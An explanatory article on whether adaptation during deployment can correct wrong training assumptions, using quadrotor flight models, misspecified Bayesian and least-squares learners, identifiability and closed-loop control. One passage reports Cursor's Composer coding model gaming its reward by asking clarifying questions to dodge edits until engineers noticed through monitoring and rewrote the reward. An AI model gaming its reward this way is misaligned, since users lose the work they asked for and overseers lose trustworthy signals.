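# Whether adaptation in deployment can correct wrong training assumptions in AI systems

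## What adaptation in deployment is, and which assumptions it may have to correct

Deployment-time adaptation is any change that an AI system makes to its own parameters, internal state or outputs in response to data it encounters in use. Aircraft designers took up the idea in the 1950s, because an autopilot with fixed settings could handle only a small part of the conditions that a fast aircraft meets. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) cites a 1957 definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance.

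Every AI system rests on assumptions people made before deployment about how the world works, what data will arrive and what people want, and some of those assumptions will be false. Part of the appeal of adaptation in deployment is that a system that keeps adjusting itself might correct them. It sometimes does, but in other cases it cannot, however long it runs. Whether it can depends first of all on what exactly is wrong.

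### A flight model trained without a load

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Its controller needs a flight model, a function that uses the drone's current motion and the motor commands to predict its motion a moment later. The controller then searches for the commands whose predicted outcome is closest to the desired path.

*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (Altawaitan and Atanasov, 2026) uses a neural network as the flight model. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and this one had about ten thousand. Weights are one kind of parameter, which is any number that a designer or a learning procedure can set. Training is the stage before service in which an optimisation procedure sets the weights. Here the procedure adjusted them until the network's predictions agreed with the motion in 500 simulated flights of a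 1 kg drone carrying no load.

In deployment, the stage after training, Altawaitan and Atanasov put the trained network on a real quadrotor and attached a 350 g payload, which raised its mass by 35%. With the weights fixed, the drone flew below its reference altitude of 1 m. In the adaptive version, the onboard computer compared predicted with recorded motion and adjusted 100 numbers, about 1% of the size of the network, leaving everything else as it was after training. The drone then reached 1 m within about seven seconds. Its root-mean-square position error fell from 13.6 to 10.7 cm on a figure-eight path and from 13.4 to 9.9 cm on a circle. Most of the error remained, and it is hard to know how much of it the load caused because the paper gives no figure for the same flights without the load.

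The model class is the set of descriptions of the world that a system can reach by changing the quantities it is allowed to adjust. During training it contained everything the whole network could compute, but in flight it contained only the variants of the trained network that those 100 numbers can produce. The in-flight class matters for judging adaptation, because a network's flexibility in training doesn't help later if most of the network is locked.

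### Four ways for an assumption to be wrong

Misspecification means that an assumption built in before deployment is false. In the strictest sense, it means that no model in the model class is true. The drone can be misspecified in four ways.

The mildest wrong assumption is a wrong value in a model of the right form. Suppose the flight model is a textbook equation in which vertical acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, minus gravity. The designers entered a mass of 1.0 kg, but with the load bolted on, the mass is 1.35 kg. The equation is still exactly right with the correct mass, so the system only has to find that value. *Taylor-Informed Predictive Cost Adaptive Control for Quadrotors with Online Gravity-Trim Adaptation* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a controller that makes this kind of correction by estimating the drone's mass, and the thrust that balances gravity, from its vertical motion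 during flight. Most adaptive control theory also assumes a known equation with unknown numbers in it, which Annaswamy and Fradkov call an idealisation.

The assumption about which data will arrive can also be wrong. For example, the drone may be unchanged, but its training flights were gentle and the job requires steep turns at speed. This difference between deployment data and training data is called distribution shift. It can cause errors because training data are limited and models are accurate only near them. A shift in the inputs would not harm a model that predicted correctly everywhere, as Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026) point out in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*. Their examples include a disease-monitoring model that moves to a hospital with different patients, and a self-driving system on roads in different weather. A load also causes some shift, since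 a heavier drone needs more thrust just to hover.

A wrong structure is a harder problem. If the same 350 g hangs from a cable, it swings, and the drone's motion also depends on the load's angle and speed. The network of Altawaitan and Atanasov receives only the drone's orientation, its velocities and the motor commands. Identical inputs can therefore lead to different motion, and no setting of the weights makes both predictions right. This is misspecification in the strict sense. Control engineers call the missing physics unmodelled dynamics, and designers sometimes leave it out on purpose to save computation. Updating still changes the model, but at best it moves the model towards the best-in-class fit, which is the member of the model class closest to the truth on the data that arrive.

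A wrong structure may do little damage in a narrow range of use. The earlier quadrotor controllers that Nguyen improves on used a linear model of flight near hover, and its predictions got worse as the drone moved further from hover. Designers can also deal with the structure before deployment. *RoVerFly* (2025) presents a single control policy, a rule that turns observations into commands, for flight with no load and with loads of varying mass on cables of varying length. Its designers no longer assumed they knew whether there would be a load.

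Finally, the objective can be wrong. The drone's controller minimises penalties for departures from the path, errors in speed and rotation, and motor effort, using weights the designers chose. The in-flight updates change 100 numbers in the flight model but don't change these penalties. Suppose the drone is carrying an open container of liquid, and its owner wants smooth flight and doesn't mind if it strays a few centimetres from the path. A more accurate flight model lets the drone follow the path more exactly, even where doing so jolts the liquid.

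Something similar happened with Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, which uses users' reactions to update the model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a reward that depended partly on the edits the model made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Without intervention, further updates would have sharply reduced the rate of editing. Engineers noticed the change through monitoring and corrected it by rewriting the reward.

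### The three places where a system can adapt

A system can change some or all of its weights, or more generally its stored parameters. Corrales and Ríos Insua distinguish methods that adapt the entire model, methods that adapt a subset, such as the last layer of a network, and methods that add new parameters beside frozen ones. Each choice determines a different model class.

A system can also adapt by changing the inputs to its computation while its weights stay fixed. For a language model, these inputs are the context, the text it receives with each request, such as instructions, worked examples and notes saved from earlier tasks. This is called in-context learning. For a robot, the input may be an internal state, such as a running estimate of the wind that the flight model uses.

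The remaining option is to leave the model as it is and correct its output. Much of classical adaptive control is close to this. Altawaitan and Atanasov say it usually adds a disturbance term with a prescribed structure, and they object that such a term poorly captures changes that depend on what the drone is doing.

A calculation with the textbook equation illustrates their point. The loaded drone weighs 1.35 kg and hovers at a thrust of 13.24 newtons. At that thrust, a model with the old mass of 1.0 kg predicts an upward acceleration of 3.43 m/s², when the true figure is zero. Subtracting 3.43 m/s² from every prediction makes the model exactly right at hover. But when the drone climbs at a thrust of 16 newtons, the corrected model predicts 2.76 m/s², and the true acceleration is 2.04 m/s². Changing the mass to 1.35 kg would have made the model right at both thrusts, whereas the constant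 correction is right only at the hover thrust, where the system learned it.

### What systems in service do today

Most deployed language models adapt through their context. According to Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*, a frontier model's weights are generally frozen once it is released. When Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a user, it is retrieving chat information from a separate database. In March, The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reported on a paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that criticizes this arrangement, in which models learn before deployment and human experts collect new data and rebuild them when conditions change.

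Newer work keeps the weights frozen and changes the text the model receives. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from The Memory Company, describes a method that distills rules in ordinary language from an agent's past successes, failures and corrections, stores them, and retrieves them for later tasks. Judging by its name, the company may have a commercial interest in this approach, but its description of the starting point agrees with the other sources. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (October 2026) also treats adapting a frozen model as a search for better text to give it.

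Cost is one reason to leave a model's weights unchanged after release, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that it is not the deciding one. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact file. If the weights change, these records no longer describe the model in use. Transformer also notes a security risk, since malicious users could teach the model to misbehave if every conversation changed its weights.

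Composer is the clearest exception. Cursor described its procedure in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson and colleagues explain that the company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, recalculates all the weights, tests the new version and then releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. So the weights do change in response to use, but only through batch updates that must pass tests before release, and the model stays fixed between releases.

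Robots offer more examples of continuous change, at least in research. Altawaitan and Atanasov's drone adapted in two ways at once, by updating its model weights and by using incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, a method that corrects motor commands with fresh sensor readings. A motion-capture system, which a delivery drone would not have, supplied its position. Flights like these show that a small onboard computer can run the updates in time, but they are poor evidence of how many commercial robots adapt this way.

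Forecasting systems can adapt in the same three places. A program that predicts electricity demand can refit its coefficients every night, carry forward an estimate of the current level of demand, or subtract its average recent error from the next forecast. The last option has the same weakness as the constant correction above. It is safer not to say which option is most common in forecasting systems.

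### What "corrected" can mean

The drone that subtracts 3.43 m/s² from every prediction has corrected its false assumption about mass in the sense that it predicts the data now arriving perfectly while it hovers. Its decisions are also good if the owner only wants it to hover. But it has not recovered its true mass of 1.35 kg, so its predictions will be wrong when it first climbs. An owner who wants to know whether the drone could lift another 200 g also needs the mass, which the correction does not supply directly.

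A system can also be correct in one of the three senses but not another. Adaptive control engineers usually aim at decisions first. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the designer's central concern is that the controlled system stays within bounds and follows its target, and whether the parameter estimates approach their true values comes second. A controller can keep the system within bounds and on target even when its estimates are wrong. Conversely, Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that being able to predict a system does not translate directly into being able to control it. For example, someone might know exactly why an overloaded drone will sink but have no motor power left to stop it.

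A report of success may therefore be evidence of better decisions or of a more accurate model, depending on what it measured. In their payload flights, Altawaitan and Atanasov measured how well the drone followed its path, which is evidence about decisions. Those figures don't show that the updated network accurately described a heavier drone. *ARCADE* (2025), another study of quadrotors with payloads, tests the two claims separately. One test updates the models on real flight data with no control applied and measures prediction error; another lets the system fly a figure-eight with a load swinging on a cable. Cursor's figures are indirect evidence about decisions. In the company's own comparison of versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

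When a system acts on its model instead of only making predictions, its actions influence the data it later learns from. Engineers call this a closed loop. For example, a drone that hovers well with its constant correction keeps hovering, so it collects only hover data, all of which is consistent with the correction. Composer is also in a closed loop, because it learns from reactions to its own output.

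Whether adaptation can correct a wrong assumption therefore depends on the kind of assumption and on what counts as success. If the model class is right and only a value within it is wrong, all three kinds of success are possible: a true description, good predictions and good decisions. If the structure is wrong, adaptation cannot reach the true description because the class does not contain it, but predictions may still become good on the data that arrive, and decisions may become good enough for the job. After a distribution shift, updates can improve the model where it now operates and damage it elsewhere. Corrales and Ríos Insua note that adaptation without labelled examples does not guarantee general accuracy and can make a model lose what it learned in training. If the objective is wrong, decisions can be bad even when the description is true and the predictions are excellent.

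Someone who has to judge an adaptive system can take the matter in this order:

1. Which assumption is false, and which sense of "corrected" does the job require?
2. If no setting of the model is right, where will the updates settle?
3. Can the available data expose the error at all? That depends partly on excitation, the variation in a system's inputs that separates the effects of its different parameters.
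4. Will the system stay stable while it adapts, given that its own actions shape its data?
5. How far can the chosen method reach: new context with fixed weights, weight updates without labels, weight updates from feedback, or an enlarged model?
6. If the objective is wrong, does anything the system receives in use carry information about what people want?
7. How does the adapted system compare with an unadapted copy, including on data that played no part in the adaptation?

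## What updating converges to when no setting of the model is right

Suppose y always equals the square of x, but a system can describe the relation only with a straight line, y = a + bx. No values of a and b are right, but the system can still update them by choosing the line with the smallest mean squared error on the data it has received. More data can't make a straight line match the curve, so the updates settle on a wrong line that depends on the inputs.

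If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. The covariance and variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also passes through the average point, where x is 1/2 and y is 1/3, so it is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, a typical miss of about 0.07. If the inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the same calculation gives y = 3x − 13/6, again with an error of 1/180. The table also shows the best line for equal amounts of data from both ranges.

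| Line | Inputs it was fitted to | Mean squared error on 0 to 1 | Mean squared error on 1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = x − 1/6 | 0 to 1 | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| y = 3x − 13/6 | 1 to 2 | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| y = 2x − 2/3 | both, equally | 16/180 | 16/180 |

Suppose the system trains on the first range and is then deployed on the second. Its error there starts at 241/180, a typical miss of 1.16, and falls to 1/180 as it adapts. An engineer who logs the error correctly records a 241-fold drop. But the system hasn't learned that y is x². Adapting improved its predictions on the second range and made them worse on the first, so if the inputs return to the first range, its error will start again at 241/180.

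This trade-off depends on how much weight the system gives old data. If it weights all its data equally and has seen as much of one range as of the other, it arrives at y = 2x − 2/3, which is sixteen times worse on either range than the line fitted to that range, and about fifteen times better than the line fitted to the other range. If it discounts old data, it follows the inputs more closely but does worse when they return to an earlier range. No amount of memory removes the error. Similarly, a network that adapts only its last layer can reweight its learned features but not replace them, and the error accumulates for as long as those features stay fixed.

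### The best-in-class fit

Squared error is one measure of how far a model is from the truth. A model that outputs probabilities needs another. Write q(y | x) for the true probability, or probability density, of y given x, and p(y | x, θ) for the model's version when its adjustable numbers have the value θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth is

D(θ) = E[ log q(y | x) − log p(y | x, θ) ]

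where E is the average over the pairs of x and y that actually arrive. The divergence is zero if the model gives the right probabilities for every input that occurs, and positive otherwise. The best-in-class fit is the value of θ that makes it smallest:

θ(best) = arg min D(θ)

Statisticians also call this the pseudo-true parameter. Nobody can compute D(θ) directly, because it contains the unknown q. But the first term doesn't depend on θ, so the same θ minimises the average of −log p(y | x, θ), known as the log-loss, which a system can estimate from its data without knowing q. For a fair coin, a model that puts the chance of heads at 3/4 has an average log-loss of 0.837 (with natural logarithms), and one that puts it at 1/2 has an average log-loss of 0.693. The divergence of the first model is the difference, 0.144.

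For straight lines the two measures pick the same winner. Let the model state that y follows a normal distribution around the line, with variance σ². Let the readings of y also carry a trace of measurement noise, which keeps the divergence finite and leaves the best line where it was. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the average log-loss in this case as

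(mean squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

so whatever σ² is, the line with the least squared error also has the least log-loss. If the system can adjust σ² as well, σ² settles at the mean squared error itself, just over 1/180. The model now treats its own wrong shape as random noise in the world. While the inputs stay between 0 and 1, it is right on average about the size of its errors. When they move to the range from 1 to 2, the mean squared error is about 241 times what the model states, until the system adapts.

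### What the convergence theorems prove

The oldest results concern Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which weights each member of the model class, and multiplies each weight by the likelihood, the probability that the member assigned to the observed data. The rescaled weights are the posterior. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a fixed set of parameter values as data accumulate. The set depends on the model, the values that the prior allows and the true distribution of the data. It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior need not settle on any fixed division of weight among them.

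Suppose a learner observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 3/4 or that it is 1/4. Both hypotheses have the same divergence from the truth, 0.144. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails commonly differ by ten or so, and a difference of ten gives odds of 3 to the power of 10, about 59,000 to one. The lead keeps changing sides forever, so the learner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis and later almost certain of the other.

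That example relies on an exact tie. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point even though the model is wrong. For exponential models, a family that includes the normal distribution, mild conditions are enough.

Maximum likelihood estimation uses no prior and chooses the θ that gives the observed data the highest probability. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Huber with very general conditions under which this estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. White's paper unifies these results and emphasises their information-theoretic meaning, which is that the limit is the θ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. Typical conditions for this convergence are that the observations come independently from one unchanging distribution, that the average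 log-loss is finite and varies smoothly with θ, and that a single θ minimises it. The limit may or may not be right about a particular quantity. For instance, the best line on the range from 0 to 1 correctly gives the average of y as 1/3, but it is wrong about y at almost every x.

The present output of a drone or a power grid depends on what happened earlier, so treating its observations as independent describes it poorly. Ljung (1978), in *Convergence analysis of parametric identification methods*, extended the theory to such dynamic systems. His results cover methods that compare measured outputs with those of a candidate model, and he does not assume that any candidate represents the true system exactly. His later survey, *Prediction Error Estimation Methods* (2002), states that when models predict the next output from past data, the estimate converges to the θ that minimises the expected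 size of the prediction errors. This expectation averages over the inputs, so the limit is a good approximation in the respects that those inputs bring out. The theorem still needs some regularity in the data. *Feedback Identification of conductance-based models* (2020) states this requirement as ergodicity, which means that the average error over a growing record must approach its expected value. Data from a world whose rules keep changing don't satisfy this. And if a learner's own actions shape its data, as in the economic models of Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, the best fit can change with its behaviour.

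In all these results, more data only brings the estimate closer to its limit. Ljung gives the rate of approach as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. In the straight-line example with inputs from 0 to 1, the estimated slope scatters around the best slope of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.32/√n, which is 0.032 after 100 observations and 0.0032 after 10,000. The mean squared distance between the best line and the curve is 1/180 regardless of n.

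Even the stated uncertainty about the best fit can be wrong. The textbook formula for a linear model assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, but the line misses the curve by more in some places than in others. In this example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.26/√n, while the true standard error is 0.32/√n, so a nominal 95% interval contains the best slope only about 88% of the time. This is one instance of White's finding that standard tests are invalid under misspecification. He offers replacements that remain valid and tests for detecting misspecification.

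In *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems*, Ljung (2001) shows that a wrong model can look convincing. He simulated two experiments on a long thin body turning about a fixed point, and fitted linear models that predict its speed of rotation around one axis from the turning force. The true relation was nearly linear in the first experiment, where the force acted 0.003 radians off that axis, and highly nonlinear in the second, where it acted 0.1 radians off. With 10,000 data points from each experiment, both models passed the standard checks on their prediction errors and had narrow confidence bands.

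| Experiment | Output variation explained when predicting one step ahead | Output variation explained when simulating from the input alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003 radians off axis | 100% | 99.39% |
| 0.1 radians off axis | 99.97% | 0.13% |

A one-step prediction can use the latest measured speed, which changes little between measurements. A simulation can use only the force, and there the second model explained almost nothing. Its noise term accounted for the rest, although the data contained essentially no noise. A deployed system that checked only its next-step predictions would have rated this model almost perfect. Ljung objects in particular to the confidence bands, which shrink to zero as data accumulate, whatever the true system is. He would prefer a linear model that keeps some uncertainty however much data it is fitted to. He also warns that a linear model obtained with one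 input may be useless for another, which is the same problem as in the straight-line example, here in a physical system.

### When Bayesian updating concentrates on the closest member

Berk's theorem deals with a posterior over a parameter, but modern Bayesian models can be much larger, with an unknown curve in place of a few numbers. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, the posterior still concentrates near the member of the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. After n observations, almost all the weight lies within a distance of order ε(n) from that member, where ε(n) shrinks to zero. Apart from some technical requirements, the theorem has two main conditions.

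One condition is that the prior gives the close neighbourhood of the best fit a weight of at least exp(−L n ε(n)²), for some constant L, since a learner that starts with almost no weight there can't gain it quickly. The other limits the richness of the class. It must be possible to cover the members in each band further from the best fit with at most exp(n ε(n)²) sets, and the data must be able to tell each set apart from the best fit.

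These sets have to be convex, which means that they contain every mixture of their members, where a mixture is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. So the best single member must also predict the data better than any mixture of the worse members in a set. This condition fails if such a mixture predicts better than any single member.

Where the conditions hold, a wrong assumption can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart treat regression, the estimation of a curve from noisy points. A learner that wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise can still find the true curve if its class of curves contains it, because only the noise assumption is wrong and the best-fitting model available to it still has the right curve.

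The coin example shows how a mixture can predict better than any of its members. Each hypothesis alone has an average log-loss of 0.837, but an equal mixture of the two puts the chance of heads at exactly 1/2 and has a log-loss of 0.693. With only two members, the learner soon loses this advantage because nearly all the weight shifts to one of them. In a class with infinitely many members, new ones can gain weight as old ones lose it. The posterior may then stay spread out permanently, and its mixture may keep achieving lower log-loss than the best single member. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Low log-loss is not always what the user wants, however, and other predictions from the same posterior can be bad.

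### Two cases in which it fails to concentrate

Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that this can go on forever. In their problem, a learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, from an infinite list of binary features, and each classifier in the class copies one feature. One good classifier is wrong at a rate μ, and all the others are wrong at a higher rate. The others are all right on easy examples, but on hard examples each is right or wrong independently, as if by the toss of a coin.

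To apply Bayes' rule, the learner has to turn classifiers into probability models. The standard way assumes that the best classifier is equally likely to err on every input. That assumption is false here because on easy examples all the other features agree and so reveal the label.

A rough calculation shows why the learner goes wrong. Suppose the good classifier errs 20% of the time and the bad ones 35%, which makes 70% of the examples hard. After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, the chance that any given bad classifier has a perfect record is about 2^−7000. But the list of bad classifiers is endless, so one with a perfect record probably appears in the first 2^7000 or so. The theorem covers priors that decline slowly along the list, so that classifier still has a prior weight of around 2^−7000. The good classifier has made about 2,000 errors, and its probability model gives the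 observed labels a probability of about 2^−7219. The lucky classifier therefore ends up with roughly 2^219 times as much posterior weight as the good one, though it will still be wrong on 35% of new examples. With twice the data, a different lucky classifier outweighs the good one by an even larger factor.

In general, the error rate of the Bayesian classifier can stay as high as any value below H(μ)/2, where

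H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

The gap is widest when the best classifier errs 20% of the time. The Bayesian classifier can then err almost 36% of the time, however much data it receives. Grünwald and Langford show the same failure for a learner that picks the single most probable classifier, and for a form of minimum description length, which picks the classifier that gives the shortest encoding of itself and the data. They also prove that the running average of Bayesian errors cannot settle above H(μ). If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, this upper limit is about 29%, and the Bayesian classifier in their construction errs about 14% of the time.

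Another algorithm succeeds on the same data, so the failure is not due to the data. This algorithm chooses the classifier with the lowest guaranteed upper bound on its error rate, calculated from the classifier's past errors and prior weight. Grünwald and Langford prove that the algorithm's error rate approaches the lowest available in the class.

The problem is contrived, and ten years later Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary regression. They generate their simplest data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The learner considers polynomials of every degree up to 50, with a substantial prior weight on the flat line, and assumes the same noise variance at every x. Only that last assumption is false,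 because the tails points have no noise. The best fit available to the learner is the flat line, with a noise variance half that of the heads points.

With 100 points, about half of them at zero, the Bayesian prediction was a curve that wiggled far from the flat true line and had a high squared error. As the sample grew, the posterior weight shifted to polynomials of ever higher degree. The points at zero caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the true line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner without them, it did very well.

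Mixtures again explain the result. A very narrow prediction at x = 0, where y never varies, scores well under log-loss, but each member of the class has a single variance for all inputs. A mixture of wiggly curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere is narrow at zero and broad elsewhere, so it matches the uneven noise better than the flat line does, but the average of those curves is a bad estimate of y.

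Grünwald and van Ommen got essentially the same results in their main experiments, which replaced the polynomials with many independent inputs. They also tried easy points near zero instead of exactly at it. AIC, BIC and cross-validation, three common ways of choosing how complex a model should be, had serious problems on these data too. A single large regression model eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have if its assumptions had been true. This evidence is weaker than the classification theorem in that it comes from simulation rather than proof, but stronger in that it involves a standard learner and uneven noise, which is common. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often the effect occurs in real data. For a deployed system, this means that updating may not find a good model even when a flexible model class contains one.

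### Giving each observation less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood to a power, written η and called the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. A value in between counts each observation as a fraction of one. In the classification example above, a power of 0.9 is enough to reverse the result. The good classifier's likelihood rises from 2^−7219 to about 2^−6497, while the lucky one's prior weight stays at about 2^−7000 because the power doesn't apply to the prior.

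The right power depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. The method is called SafeBayes, and it works as follows:

1. Take a candidate value of η and go through the data in order.
2. Before each observation, compute the posterior from the earlier observations with that η.
3. Draw a member at random from this posterior and work out the log-loss it can be expected to have on the new observation.
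4. Add up these losses, and choose the η between 0 and 1 with the smallest total.

In its third step, SafeBayes scores members drawn at random from the posterior, whereas an ordinary Bayesian score would judge the mixture as a whole. In the coin example, the equal mixture scores 0.693 and a member drawn at random from it scores 0.837. SafeBayes therefore does not favor a posterior that predicts well only as a mixture, and it moves to a smaller η at which the posterior is better concentrated. In the polynomial experiment it chose about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. Choosing η by Bayes' rule instead left the learner overfitting. Grünwald and van Ommen report that, across the experiments, SafeBayes was much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

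To choose η, the learner has to compute a whole sequence of posteriors for every candidate value, which may be too much for a small onboard computer. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.4 also means that it takes two and a half times as many observations to overcome the same prior, a disadvantage in a system that is supposed to adapt quickly. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine if log-loss itself is what matters.

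The power also leaves the model class unchanged, so it only improves the chance of reaching the best fit within that class. The coin learner with two false hypotheses still swings between them at η = 0.4, though after a difference of ten between heads and tails its odds are 81 to one instead of 59,000 to one. The straight-line learner still settles on y = x − 1/6 and still has an error of 241/180 on the other range.

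In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) tested SafeBayes against three other ways of choosing the power η. They mainly checked whether each method's credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, contain the best fit at the stated rate. The best-performing method adjusts η until the regions do so on resampled versions of the data. This is unsurprising, since it is the only one of the four designed for that purpose, and Martin helped devise it. All four methods performed well in some examples, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them.

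A single power also cannot give the right posterior width for every quantity in the straight-line example. The textbook posterior for the slope is too narrow, and a power of about 0.64 would widen it by the right amount. But the posterior for the line's height at the midpoint, x = 1/2, is already correct, and the same power would make it about 25% too wide.

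## Whether the data can reveal the error

Sometimes the data do not even determine a single best fit. Suppose that y = a + bx is the correct form, that the true values are a = 1 and b = 3, and that x is 2 in every reading the system takes. Then y is always 7, and the readings determine only the sum a + 2b. The pairs (a, b) = (1, 3), (3, 2) and (7, 0) all fit perfectly, and another million readings at x = 2 would not rule any of them out. A single reading at x = 3 would distinguish them, because they predict 10, 9 and 7 there.

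A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. In this example, a + 2b is identifiable, but a and b separately are not. Similarly, data from the hovering drone that subtracts a constant from its predictions cannot distinguish a wrong mass from a constant offset, because the two have the same effect at one fixed thrust.

The system can still update here, and the updates can look successful. Many adaptive systems adjust their parameters in small steps that reduce the current squared error. With x stuck at 2, every such step changes b by twice as much as a, so 2a − b never changes. Suppose training left the system with a = 1 and b = 0. It predicts 1 where the truth is 7, and it moves to a = 2.2 and b = 2.4, where the error is zero and the updates stop. But 2a − b is still 2, as it was after training, and its true value is −1. This part of the false assumption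 survives because data at x = 2 give no information about 2a − b.

*Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction* (Boffi and Slotine, 2019) examines which of the many perfect fits an adaptive controller finds. It proves that the standard update rules lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. In the example, that is a = 1.4 and b = 2.8 if the system starts from zero. Other rules can lead to a fit in which most parameters are zero. So when several fits match the data perfectly, the starting values and the update rule determine which one the controller finds.

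### How much variation is enough

Engineers have an exact condition for the variation a system needs, called persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which in the example is (1, x). In the definition that Annaswamy and Fradkov give, φ is persistently exciting if it stays bounded and there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α I, integrating from t to t + T, for every t ≥ t₀

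where I is the identity matrix. To read the inequality, take any error v in the parameters, scaled to length one. That error changes the prediction by v · φ, and the condition requires the square of this change, added up over the window, to be at least α. Every possible parameter error must therefore show up in the predictions, by a guaranteed amount, in every window.

With x fixed at 2, overestimating a by 2 and underestimating b by 1 does not change the predictions, so the condition fails. If x alternates between 1 and 3, the condition holds, with α about 0.17T over whole cycles. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the condition as necessary and sufficient for learning the true parameters in the standard problems, which assume a known equation. One sharp manoeuvre after take-off, followed by an hour of hovering, does not satisfy it, which matters if the drone's mass can change during that hour.

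When readings are noisy, how much x varies also matters. The standard error of an estimated slope is σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of x, and n is the number of readings. If x alternates between 1.9 and 2.1 instead of 1 and 3, the system needs 100 times as many readings to estimate b as precisely.

Data may have enough excitation to determine a model's parameters but too little to show that the model class is wrong. Suppose that y is really x², as in the earlier straight-line example, but that x only ever takes the values 1 and 2. The line y = 3x − 2 fits every reading exactly, and the readings fully determine its slope and intercept. The error appears only when x takes a third value. At x = 3, for example, the line predicts 7, but the true value is 9.

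### When the system's own actions shape the data

Now let x be a deviation from a target, such as a room that is too warm, and let u be the correction that a controller applies. The next deviation is ax + bu plus noise. If the controller always sets u = −Kx, for some fixed gain K, then

next x = (a − bK)x + noise

The noise keeps x moving, but u is always exactly proportional to x, so the data determine only a − bK. The table gives this coefficient for three systems under three gains.

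| True a and b | K = 0 (controller off) | K = 1 | K = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At K = 1 the three systems produce statistically identical records, however long the controller runs, but the operator should act very differently in each. In the last system the corrections have no effect, so the operator could switch the controller off and save the effort. Switching it off in the middle system would make deviations double at every step.

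Changing the gain to 1.5 separates them. After 100 steps, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about 0.1, small enough to tell 0.25 from −0.25 or 0.5. If the estimate is near 0.25, solving a − b = 0.5 and a − 1.5b = 0.25 gives a = 1 and b = 0.5. A command signal that varies independently of x would also work, and Annaswamy and Fradkov note that designers are often free to choose one. Rootzén and Sternby show in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation* (1984) that certain control laws make least-squares estimates converge to the true values in a closed loop.

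An adaptive controller supplies some of this variation itself, because its gain changes whenever its estimates do. But the variation fades as the estimates settle, and they can settle too early. Take a system with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and noise of variance 1, whose controller has to keep the average of x² + u² low. Suppose the controller estimates that a = 0.9 and b = 0. With b = 0, corrections would add to u² without reducing x², so it sets K = 0. The next x is then 0.9x plus noise, as predicted. The average of x² + u² is 5.26, while the best gain, about 0.62, would reduce it to 2.12. The model class includes the true system here, but the wrong estimate of b prevents the actions that would test that estimate.

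Something similar can happen to a controller that starts without such a fixed assumption. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1985 result by Becker and colleagues that an adaptive controller's parameter estimates can converge to false values with positive probability. They also describe a fix by Campi and Kumar, who add a term to the least-squares criterion that favours models under which good control performance is achievable. This bias makes sense because a system that underestimates its controls leaves them unused and never gets data showing the error, while overestimating them leads the system to use them and produces that data.

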